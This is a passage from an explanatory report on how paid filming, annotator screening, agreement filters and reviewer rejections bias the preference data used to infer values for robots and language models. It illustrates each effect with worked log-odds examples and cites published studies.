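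The less accurate model does better here because its mistake cancels an error in the prior, which gives tea and coffee equal probability although twice as many people want coffee. With the right prior, the first model would do as well as the second. This cancellation can't explain the result with the coloured tiles, because each reward function appeared equally often and the robot's prior gave them equal probability. But other errors could interact in similar ways.

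Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model.

The literal assumption is an unsafe default for some kinds of departure. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases and found that some biases made their rewards easier to infer, if the system knew about them. Wrongly assuming noisily rational choice did much more damage than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a larger one further away, and a system making this assumption then infers that the larger one is worth little to them.

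### Systems that expect to be taught

The case for pedagogic systems is strongest when demonstrations are scarce. In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) trained artificial teachers and learners to arrange three blocks with a simulated robot arm. Suppose the green block is next to the red one and the teacher wants the blue block next to the green. If the teacher moves the blue block over, it ends up close to both, and the goal is unclear. Moving the green block to the blue one instead makes the goal obvious.

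The researchers gave the *pedagogical* teacher an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its movements. In situations chosen to be ambiguous, it gave the same demonstration for two different goals 9% of the time, compared with 64% for a *naive* teacher. They trained a *pragmatic* learner with the same kind of extra reward. The table shows how often each learner identified the teacher's goal.

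| Teacher | Learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Literal | 30.9% | 75.3% |
| Pedagogical | Literal | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Naive | Pragmatic | 61.3% | 76.0% |
| Pedagogical | Pragmatic | 69.2% | 84.7% |

Both changes helped a lot with 100 demonstrations per goal and much less with 1,000. The pragmatic learner did better even with the naive teacher. This need not contradict Milli and Dragan's ranking, because this learner does not assume that anyone is teaching. It has only learned to act in ways that make its own goals easy to tell apart, so a naive teacher does not violate its assumptions. The experiment also involved no people, who teach less consistently.

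Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) reply more directly to Milli and Dragan in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. They argue that a pedagogic robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a small tower. One target shape needs two more blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top.

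If the person places a block at the side, a literal robot reasons much as it did about the pavement. This move is the only good one for the first shape, but one of two equally good moves for the second. If b is the robot's initial probability that the person wants the first shape, the probability after the move is

2b / (1 + b)

With even odds this is 2/3, the same as the literal robot's probability that the grass is off limits. It stays at 2/3 however rational the robot believes the person to be. If b is below 1/3, the probability is below 1/2, so the robot completes the second shape, and no move the person makes can prevent it. A pedagogic robot reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have built upwards to show it, so it takes a block at the side to mean that the person wants the first shape. The person loses nothing by signalling here, because either shape can start with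 the move that identifies it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac computed this example and did not test it with people. The benefit depends on whether people use the signal. Suppose 20% of people want the first shape and the robot knows this. The literal robot always builds the second shape, so it is wrong 20% of the time whether or not people signal. The pedagogic robot is never wrong with people who signal, but it is wrong 40% of the time with people who don't, because half of those who want the second shape happen to start at the side.

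People might accept that risk in a live task, because someone who sees the robot build the wrong shape can learn to start with the other move next time. Someone whose demonstration is already in a dataset can't adjust this way, so the argument from control is much weaker for recordings.

A system that learns from recordings could instead try to work out who was teaching. In the 2020 paper, Ho and colleagues tested a simulated observer that was unsure whether each person was teaching. After watching people cross the coloured tiles, it assigned a probability of teaching only about 9 percentage points higher to those who were showing than to those who were not. A record of each demonstrator's instructions would be better evidence, although by Milli and Dragan's measure 30% of people told to teach behaved more like people who were simply doing the task.

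## Paid workers who film themselves for robot training

In a fast-growing trade, companies pay people to strap a camera to their head and film themselves cooking, cleaning, sewing or packing, so that robots can learn from the video. These workers get detailed instructions. The footage, which the industry calls *egocentric data*, is cheap because recording it doesn't require a robot, and it shows people's hands close up in real homes and workplaces.

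### Who collects the video, and what it pays

The Chinese business site Huxiu describes this trade in *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (2026; roughly, "Ten yuan an hour: she sold herself to the robots"). Some companies make the cameras, others recruit people and process their video, and robot developers buy the result. An order can pass through several subcontractors before anyone puts on a camera.

The largest totals come from the companies themselves. Memories.ai, a San Francisco startup, says its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month of a trial (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). It aims for more than 10 million hours by March 2027 and says its customers include three of the top five AI labs, which it won't name. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people. The founder of Figure, an American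 robot maker, said in October 2026 that people had uploaded 37.5 million videos to its app, Index.

Huxiu reports that Nvidia trained GR00T 2, a robot model released in November 2026, on just over 400,000 hours of first-person video along with other data. Across 72 test tasks, the robot's average progress through a task rose from 50% without this video to 70% with all of it, so developers have a good reason to buy more.

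Pay varies widely. A Wired reporter who tried three platforms for *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money* (2026) earned $21.55 in a week. One of the platforms, Kled, paid $1 for nine videos and 97 holiday photos. The Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) describes a couple who earned $1,200 each. Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026) covers workers in India.

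| Who records | Pay per hour of video | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Waffle Video, US | $25 | *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money* |
| Users of Luel, US | $6.60 | *I Spent a Week Recording Myself Doing Chores for Money* |
| A worker for Instawork, Los Angeles | $40 | Los Angeles Times |
| A housewife in Chennai, India | 250 rupees (just over $2) | Dawn |
| Users of Mifeng's app, China | 20–45 yuan (about $3–7) | Huxiu |
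| A garment worker, China | 10 yuan (about $1.50), on top of wages | Huxiu |

The garment worker gets the extra money for wearing the camera during a normal shift. Luel, Waffle and Mifeng pay only for video they accept, which gives people a reason to film whatever they think will be accepted.

### Choosing a chore and filming it

Paid filming affects a clip's content before the camera is on, because someone has to decide what to film. Micro1, a Californian data company, requires at least 10 hours of video a week and tells people to film what they would want a robot to do, according to Yang's CNN report, *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. People who run out of chores have to think up more. Gao Bo, a mother in Shandong province, films herself doing housework for six hours a day and told Rest of World that her repeated cleaning has left the apartment spotless.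 The Wired reporter poured Diet Coke back and forth between glasses until it went flat.

A system that treated the number of clips as evidence of people's priorities would therefore overestimate how much Gao cares about cleaning, since Gao does much of it for the 20 yuan an hour. If the platform chooses the chore, the clip doesn't show whether the worker would have chosen to do it, but it can still show *how* they do it, such as whether they rinse a plate before stacking it.

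The recording software influences that too. *Open-AoE* (2026), a dataset from the Chinese company Ant Group, comes from phones that start recording when hands appear and stop when they leave the frame. If a hand reaches the edge, a voice tells the wearer to adjust, and the phone also flags "non-standard actions". In Chennai, Nagireddy Sriramyachandra's app blares "hands not detected" when she records badly. The Wired reporter hunched over a cucumber to keep all ten fingers in view, and an Instawork worker in Los Angeles described each step aloud because a manager had told him to. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2026 that Micro1 also asks for visible hands and a natural speed, which is hard to keep up while thinking about the camera.

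### Getting a clip accepted

Micro1 has both software and people review the videos. Luel requires hands to be visible 95% of the time. It rejected the Wired reporter's five-minute video of washing up, in which hands were visible in 83% of the frames it sampled. A few days later it reversed the decision and paid 55 cents.

Luel's rule is hard to meet. In *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) describe 10,124 hours of video filmed by 12,227 people, mostly at work. The researchers had already removed recordings in which the hands were mostly out of view, and cut long stretches without hands. Their software still found at least one hand in only 94.7% of the remaining frames, just under Luel's threshold, although Luel may count differently.

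Rejections also teach people what to avoid. Azzam and Samra Ahmed, the couple who earned $1,200 each, were not paid for one cooking video because steam had blocked the picture, and they have avoided steamy dishes since. The rule therefore removes some clips from the data and discourages people from filming others.

Suppose someone likes steamy and dry dishes equally, but reviewers accept 30% of the steamy clips and 90% of the dry ones. Suppose also that getting paid for a clip is worth 2 units to this person. Under noisily rational choice with β = 1, the log-odds of a dry dish in the dataset are

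2 × (0.9 − 0.3) + ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.20 + 1.10 = 2.30

The first term comes from the cook anticipating the reviewers, and the second from the reviewers' deletions. Dry dishes end up outnumbering steamy ones ten to one, so a system that didn't account for the steam would infer that this person strongly dislikes soup. A log of the rejected clips would let an analyst remove the second term, 1.10. The first term, 1.20, would remain, because the log can't include soups that were never filmed.

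### Cuts inside a clip

Software can also cut the revealing part out of a clip. In HubEgo-100K, people named a task but followed no script, and a program then kept only the parts where their hands were performing that task. An estimated 96.9% of the remaining footage is on task.

By contrast, Sunain, a data company with more than 1,400 contributors in Los Angeles, wants footage of people switching between tasks. Its co-founder, Shahbaz Magsi, gives the example of someone who is cooking, hears a tap running in the bathroom, goes to turn it off and returns to the stove. He thinks robots need to learn this kind of switching.

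Suppose a tap is running in 200 recordings of people chopping vegetables. The cook goes to turn it off in 150 of them and carries on chopping in the other 50, so the log-odds of turning it off are +1.10. If the software cuts 90% of the walks to the tap as off-task and keeps the chopping, 15 walks remain against 50 cases of carrying on. The log-odds fall to −1.20, and people appear to prefer letting the tap run.

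Privacy rules may remove more important footage, such as recordings of workers being careful around children. Amirian and colleagues use software to look for children, other people's faces and private text. They cut every frame in which the software finds a child, plus five seconds on either side. This protects children who never agreed to appear, and it would be wrong to stop. But it would also delete most footage of a worker putting down a knife because a child has come near, much as the success filter deleted recordings of operators who stopped packing a box when a child reached in. A robot trained on the remaining footage would have to learn from some other source to be careful around children.

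### How much gets thrown away

In November 2025 the Los Angeles Times described Naveen Kumar folding hand towels in front of a camera for Objectways, a data company with offices in Karur, southern India. He had to pick up each towel with his right hand, shake it straight with both hands, fold it three times and put it in the left corner of the desk. If he took more than a minute or missed a step, he had to start again. Kumar said the team sometimes had to delete "nearly 150 or 200 videos" because of "silly errors" in folding or placing items.

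Objectways sent its client 200 towel videos. If the deleted videos were in addition to those 200, the team discarded 43–50% of what it filmed, but the article doesn't connect the two numbers. The surviving videos show towels going to the left corner because the instructions required it, so they aren't evidence of where Kumar would put a towel at home.

Other figures are just as rough. Huxiu's reporter filmed about 30 minutes of chores such as wiping tables for Mifeng, which accepted just over 20 minutes of it and paid less than 10 yuan. Mifeng rejects video for reasons such as a blocked lens, an incomplete task or movements that don't meet its standard. Clients may later reject video that the platform accepted. Kled's founder, Avi Patel, told Wired that about 95% of uploads from Nigeria were useless duplicates or fraudulent, and that the company had pulled out of the country. Pulling out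 also excluded the Nigerians who had sent honest recordings.

None of these figures could serve as a retention probability, because they don't show whether reviewers reject clips that show some choices, such as rinsing a plate before stacking it, more often than others.

### What the person behind the camera knows

People who film at home for these platforms usually know that a robot will learn from them and that someone will check the clip. They may try to set a good example, as Treiman's players did when they trained an AI to divide money. They may also exaggerate the parts that matter, as people did when they looped over safe tiles to teach an observer, or they may just clean more thoroughly than usual. The Wired reporter scrubbed dishes "until they're sparkling" and said the apartment had never been so clean. Many contributors also have little time to get used to the camera. In HubEgo-100K,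 the median person recorded 21 minutes in total.

Some factory workers know much less about what their footage is for. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur for $90 a month. Her employer had told her to wear a camera three times. She didn't know the footage would train robots until NPR's reporter told her.

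Kirubakaran had never heard about the robot, so she can't have been trying to teach it. But she knew about the camera and could reasonably have assumed that her employer would watch the video. She may have worked faster or taken fewer breaks as a result, just as hospital staff clean their hands more often when an auditor is nearby. Her footage also shows few choices of her own, because the factory decides what she packs and for how long. A system that inferred values from the footage would learn more about the factory's priorities than hers.

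Keeping workers uninformed to get more natural behaviour is a mistake, because it removes the influence of knowing the video's purpose but leaves the employer's influence, and it takes away the worker's chance to refuse. Astha Kapoor, who studies the effects of technology on people at the Aapti Institute in India, calls the practice exploitation. The arrangement at the Chinese garment factory is slightly better, because workers are paid for wearing the camera whether or not a clip is any good. But Huxiu found that many of them didn't know what the video was for either.

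Workers at China's robot training centres know what the recordings are for and have little say in what they do. SiliconANGLE's *China is employing armies of human ‘cyber laborers’ to train humanoid robots* (2026) describes hundreds of young people in virtual-reality headsets and exoskeletons at one company's site. Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026) describes rows of robots repeatedly picking up water bottles and sliding trays into microwaves, while people in motion-capture suits fold laundry. According to Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026), a centre in Wuhan employs 40 trainers and produces more than 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, which is more than 500 per trainer, or about one a minute over an eight-hour day.

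Paid trainers may come to move unlike an ordinary person at home, because they are practised, tired or hurrying to meet a target. This is a greater risk than someone mistaking repetition for desire, for example by reading 500 pick-ups of a bottle as a sign of thirst. The trainers probably also get used to being recorded sooner than someone who films for 21 minutes. Rani N., who films herself folding towels in a mock bedroom at Objectways, makes about 90 videos a day and told AFP, the news agency behind Dawn's article, that she feels as if she is always wearing a camera.

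| Situation | Likely effects | Closest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| At home, knowing the purpose | Extra tidiness, deliberate teaching, avoiding chores that reviewers reject | Experiments with money games and coloured tiles |
| In a factory, not knowing it | Working to please the employer, but no deliberate teaching | Hospital staff with and without an auditor |
| In a training centre | Set tasks, practised movements, fatigue | None beyond daily output |

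The measurements in the last column come from other settings. The news stories and dataset papers on first-person video document incentives and filters, but none measures a change in the values a system would infer. No published study appears to compare staged and unstaged footage of the same chore. Factories would be a good place to start, because many already count each worker's output and could compare it before and after the cameras arrived. Some factory owners in southern China are reluctant to take part because they fear the equipment will slow people down, so they would have reason to want the answer.

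### Movements and priorities

Robot developers could reply that they buy this video to teach movement, and that Gao's reasons for cleaning don't affect how she holds a cloth. This is mostly right for grips and reaches, since being observed seems to change skill very little. But her reasons matter if a developer also uses the clips to decide what a household robot should do unprompted, such as how clean a kitchen has to be or when to interrupt one job for another.

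Even then, some of the performance may be welcome. Micro1 asks people to film what they would want a robot to do, so an unusually thorough scrub may be a fair guide to how they think a robot should clean. But the lack of steamy dishes isn't a guide to what the Ahmeds think a robot should cook, since they gave those dishes up to get paid.

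## Annotators who write and rank answers for language models

Language models learn how to answer people largely from *annotators*, who are paid to write, rate or compare answers. Annotators usually follow a developer's guidelines, and a reviewer often checks their work. Like people paid to film their chores, they can lose money if the reviewer dislikes the result, and developers discard some of what they produce.

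### Written answers and comparisons

Annotators answer requests, for example by writing a recipe or a summary, and the model learns to imitate their answers. These answers are demonstrations in the strict sense. Annotators also compare pairs of the model's answers and record which is better.

Comparisons are the usual input to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). The developer first fits a *reward model*, a network that scores each answer, to predict the annotators' choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. The reward model is usually fitted by assuming noisily rational choice with β = 1, so filters can distort its scores much as they distort values inferred from kitchen clips.

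OpenAI's InstructGPT is a 2022 version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. It first imitated answers that annotators had written, then learned from their rankings of its own answers.

A developer can introduce selection by choosing which annotators to hire, which of their labels to keep, and which whole examples to leave out of training.

### Hiring people who agree

According to Lodoen and Orchard's *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI screened for annotators who agreed with each other, and they agreed 76% of the time. Anthropic instead chose people who wrote well, expecting them to judge answers well too, and its agreement rate was 63%.

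Screening for agreement can make preferences look stronger than they are. If every comparison were equally lopsided, two annotators who agreed 63% of the time would each pick the more popular answer 75% of the time, and a reward model would infer a reward gap of 1.1. At 76% agreement, they would each pick it 86% of the time, and the inferred gap would be 1.8. The two companies used different tasks, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the difference came from screening.

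Hiring matters even more for written answers than for rankings, because a written answer usually has one author and no other annotators to outvote them. Whoever passes the screening decides how long, blunt or cautious the answer is.

Selection also continues after hiring. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) recruited people with arts or humanities degrees to judge persuasive text. If the researchers rejected an annotator's work, they barred that person from later batches and sent the work to a list of high performers, who redid 15.9% of the labels. A few of the 18 people who delivered annotations did most of the batches.

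### Keeping the labels people agree on

Developers often collect several labels for each example and keep only the examples on which people agree. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether a language model knows when to apply a user's saved preferences, kept only cases on which all three annotators agreed. It dropped cases such as a distinctive formatting style in a formal message, which some annotators found readable and others found inappropriate. This rule is reasonable for a test, where every item needs a clear answer, but in training data it would exaggerate people's preferences.

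Suppose 70% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, and three annotators judge each of many similar pairs.

| What the developer trains on | Share of pairs kept | Share of labels for the shorter answer | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every label | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| The majority label for each pair | 100% | 78% | 1.29 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 37% | 93% | 2.54 |

Keeping only the pairs on which n annotators agree raises the odds of each preference to the power n, which multiplies the log-odds by n. This can't reverse a preference, as the reviewer who liked tidy kitchens could by adding a constant to the log-odds, but with three annotators it makes every preference look three times as strong. It also removes a larger share of contested pairs, keeping 86% of pairs on which people split 95 to 5 but only 25% of those on which they split evenly.

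Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two datasets in *Diverging Preferences* to find out why annotators disagree. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of answers, four annotators compared each pair. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues had restored the high-disagreement examples that the original release of HelpSteer2 excluded.

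They then read samples of the contested pairs and assigned reasons, often more than one per pair. The most common were:

| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

In one example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and people can reasonably prefer either. But the researchers inferred the annotators' reasons from the answers, so a choice that looks reasonable could still have been a careless click.

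Reward models mostly fail to distinguish answers that annotators agree on from answers they dispute. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, it rated one answer above the other by 1.57 points on pairs where annotators agreed and by 1.22 points where they disagreed. A language model trained on such scores would learn to favour one group's preferred answer almost as strongly as an answer everyone preferred.

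### Removing inconsistent annotators

Filtering annotators by consistency seems fairer than filtering them by agreement, because people can hold an unusual view consistently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show that filtering by consistency can still change a dataset's verdicts. In PluriHarms, one of two datasets they studied, 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

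The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing either half would shift the overall average by half that gap, or about 6.6 points, although Ghafouri and colleagues also describe the full 13.19 points as the shift that filtering causes.

Some of the gap may come from the scale. The researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent. Someone who rates everything above 90 will always count as consistent by this measure, so a consistency filter could favour people who call nearly everything harmful over people who use the middle of the scale. Four of the seven pairs also differed enough in meaning that one prompt deserved a higher rating, so some of the "inconsistent" annotators may just have noticed the difference.

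Other inconsistent ratings are harder to excuse. One annotator gave a score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a rewording of the same request. In PRISM, the second dataset, someone rated an identical reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 such large changes in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, meaning the person had no real opinion, and 14 as preferences people had formed on the spot. In one of the 14, an annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. If so, deleting those two ratings would discard evidence that the person cared about both balance and candour, while deleting the ratings of the reply to "Hello" would lose nothing.

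Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

### What annotators read before they choose

Reward models are trained as if annotators chose between two whole answers, but annotators often don't read to the end. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid 300 people $3 each to judge ten pairs of answers. The text was blurred until participants moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record what they read. The resulting dataset, PreferRead, covers 1,000 pairs, each judged by three annotators.

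Participants skipped more words towards the end of an answer, especially in the answer they rejected. So if an answer opens well and ends with a dangerous mistake, the annotator may choose it for its opening, and the reward model will also learn to reward the mistake. The blurring may have encouraged skipping, since some participants in a pilot complained that it slowed them down.

The recordings also give little evidence that people disagree because they rush. Annotators who disagreed read slightly slower than those who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315, and read about the same share of the text. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two answers, though people who agreed were more likely to have reread something. An agreement filter would therefore remove many choices that people found difficult, along with any careless ones.

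### Guessing what the client wants

Even a carefully chosen label may not record the annotator's own preference. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes annotators as intermediaries who read on behalf of someone else. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), a study of companies that label images, found that clients' wishes pass down a chain to the labellers, and that managers sometimes impose the client's view when interpretations of an image differ.

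Companies catch careless workers by mixing in *golden questions*, which have known answers, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to tie pay to the results. This works well if the question has a right answer. But if it asks which of two poems is better, the "known" answer is the taste of whoever wrote the test, and both the test and the pay push workers toward that taste.

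Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B by v, earns a bonus worth b for matching the checker, and thinks the checker will choose A with probability q. Under noisily rational choice with β = 1, the log-odds of labelling A as better are

v + b(2q − 1)

If the annotator mildly prefers a short answer (v = 0.5), the bonus is worth 2, and the annotator sees a 20% chance that the checker wants the short answer, the total is 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. The annotator then picks the short answer 33% of the time, instead of the 62% expected without the bonus, and the reward model infers a preference for long answers.

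If annotators read the same guidelines and make the same guess, their labels will agree, and an agreement filter will keep them. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by violence. The researchers' detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would accept.

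A label that follows the guidelines is good evidence of the company's policy. A company can reasonably decide that its model should refuse certain requests, just as Tesla can decide that its cars should stop at stop signs. But it is a mistake to describe the result as what people prefer.

### Checking against an expert or against oneself

A company that wants to catch careless annotators can have an expert label some of the same comparisons, or it can show annotators some comparisons twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse both checks with a model in which an annotator judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The chances of passing a single check are

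agreement with the expert = (1 + cη)/2

agreement with oneself = (1 + (1 − δ)η)/2

Here c measures how well the annotator's tastes match the expert's, on a scale from −1 to 1. δ measures how often a careful annotator wavers. The table uses δ = 0.1 and also includes an annotator who follows a rule instead of reading.

| Annotator | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with oneself |
|---|---|---|
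| Careful, with tastes like the expert's (c = 0.6) | 80% | 95% |
| Careful, with different tastes (c = −0.2) | 40% | 95% |
| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer answer | Depends on the expert | 100% |

The expert check rewards annotators for sharing the expert's tastes. An annotator who usually disagrees with the expert would score higher by flipping a coin, and higher still by imitating the expert. The repeat check rewards consistency, so careful annotators who disagree with the expert can still score well, but the highest score goes to someone who doesn't read. Annotators can also pass by remembering their first answer and repeating it.

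Expert checks are expensive too. On three of the four preference datasets Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal checker would need 100 to 500 labels per annotator to tell careful from careless work with reasonable confidence, because so many comparisons were close. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well have the experts do the annotating.

### Experiments on pay, purpose and wording

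No published experiment appears to compare preference annotators who know they are being checked with annotators who don't. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of labelling.

Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues note in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* that earlier research found higher pay made online workers more willing to take a task, or faster at it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that a bonus for accuracy had no effect when they asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half could earn £0.75 on top of £1.95 if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus was worth only 7.5 pence to the average person, and the figures had right answers, so the result is weak evidence about whether a larger bonus would make someone guess a client's tastes.

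People marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to type in the correct figure for each one they marked. Annotators who have to justify a refusal or an unusual ranking might similarly choose the option that needs no explanation. Beck and colleagues also found that people with a favourable view of AI missed more of its errors, so the choice of annotators matters even for factual questions.

For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired about 2,500 online workers to label medical images. Workers told that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers were more likely to take part and labelled more images than workers told nothing about the purpose, but their labels weren't significantly better. A third group, told that the researchers would discard their work, produced worse labels. Knowing the purpose affected effort in this study, and it may also affect what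 people choose, as it did when players trained an AI to divide money fairly. One labeller interviewed for *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (2022) reported always keeping the AI's training in mind, but an interview can't show whether this changed the labels.

The strongest experiment varied what people thought their label would decide. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up simple rules for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments. One group of workers saw a rule, such as a ban on certain kinds of dog, and judged whether each example broke it. Another group never saw the rule and only noted whether each example had the prohibited features, such as whether the dog was large. The researchers then applied the rule to the second group's answers. Each rule had 2,000 examples, and 20 people in each group labelled each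 example.

People were less likely to find a violation when they judged the rule directly, although the two methods should logically give the same verdicts. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets. The difference remained after the researchers told the second group the setting, for instance that the clothes were for an office or school. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone. Image and text classifiers trained on the second group's labels were too harsh. They lost as much accuracy in predicting people's direct judgements as they would have if 20–40% of their training labels had been random noise.

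Developers who ask annotators whether an answer "contains medical advice" and then make the model refuse all such answers may get a stricter model than the same annotators would have chosen. To learn when people think a model should refuse, developers should ask them directly.

### Strained annotators

Working conditions could also shift labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under sustained stress come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If stressed annotators produce a fraction f of the labels, and stress raises their chance of choosing the comforting answer by d, the average chance across all labels rises by f × d.

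With f = 0.2 and d = 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward model infers a reward gap of 0.12 when the true gap is zero. RLHF can then amplify this error. In an idealised version, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. At λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

More labels from the same workplaces wouldn't remove the shift, and they would add less information than the same number of labels from independent annotators. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent people.

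These numbers are illustrative, and the paper offers a framework for auditing rather than evidence of an effect. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material, rather than from people who rank answers. A company with time-stamped labels could test the idea by checking whether annotators' choices drift after they handle distressing prompts.

### Telling carelessness from disagreement

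The best argument for filtering is that careless labels obscure what careful annotators prefer. Suppose 80% of careful annotators prefer answer A, and 30% of all labels are random. A then gets 71% of the labels, and the inferred gap between the two answers falls from 1.39 to 0.90 in log-odds. Removing the random labels would restore the original gap. Liu and colleagues cite several datasets in which more than 20% of preference labels are noise, and earlier work in which models got worse as noise increased.

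Filtering by agreement doesn't distinguish random choices from a minority view, but asking the same annotators again does. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 over a pair of answers, so that two different people agree 52% of the time. If everyone wavers, picking the more popular answer 60% of the time, each person will also agree with their own earlier choice only 52% of the time. If 60% firmly prefer one answer and 40% the other, each person will agree with their earlier choice every time. The more often people agree with themselves than with each other, the more of the disagreement comes from real differences in preference.

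The repeat should come after a delay, with the two answers swapped and sometimes with the request reworded, so that memory or a habit of picking the left-hand answer isn't mistaken for a preference. The test still won't detect annotators who understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both will be consistent, and only asking for their reasons will reveal the misunderstanding.

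How much disagreement to expect depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement is noise when people count how often a name appears in a document, but worth keeping when they judge whether a text is sexist. Many tasks fall in between. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) examined four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One chose "neither" most often and another found the most contradictions, so even the answer to a question about logic can depend on the annotator's habits.

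### Feedback from ordinary users

ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to their own question and asks which they prefer. Users have no client to please. They also know what they meant, which should remove disagreements over unclear requests, about a fifth of the disagreements in Zhang and colleagues' samples. But users have little reason to choose carefully, and companies can't easily ask them to judge the same pair again. Users who choose may also differ from those who don't.

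Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to find the careful ones. The company generates the two answers with a stronger and a weaker model. If μ is the share of comparisons that the stronger model should win, a user whose attentiveness is η picks its answer with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

With μ = 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model's answer 70% of the time seems fully attentive, and one who picks it half the time seems to be clicking at random. The company then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive.

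The filter has the same problem as the expert check. A user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers, and picks the stronger model's only 40% of the time, gets an estimated attentiveness of zero, however carefully they read. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users so that μ can differ between groups. Without that step, the filter would remove users with minority tastes along with inattentive users.

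## Statistical and practical corrections

If reviewers dropped clips at known rates, simple arithmetic can correct the bias. If they dropped clips for reasons the dataset doesn't record, the correction needs outside information and stronger assumptions. If people acted differently because they were being recorded, the only remedy is to collect different recordings.

### Weighting the clips that remain

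The standard correction for dropped records is to weight each remaining one by the inverse of its probability of being kept. Out of every 100 clips in the kitchen example, the reviewer kept 36 with wiping and 18 without. The probabilities of being kept were 0.9 and 0.3, so dividing 36 by 0.9 and 18 by 0.3 gives the original counts of 40 and 60.

Manski and Lerman weight each observed choice by that option's share in the population divided by its share in the sample. The weight is 0.4/0.667, or 0.6, for wiping and 0.6/0.333, or 1.8, for not wiping. The second weight is again three times the first, and only that ratio matters. *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights*, a guide to the statistics package choicer, tests the method on a simulated population that chooses among four options. The rarest option has a true share of 15%, but the sample contains equal numbers of people who chose each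 option. An unweighted model estimates the rarest option's share at 24.6%, and a weighted model estimates it at 14.9%.

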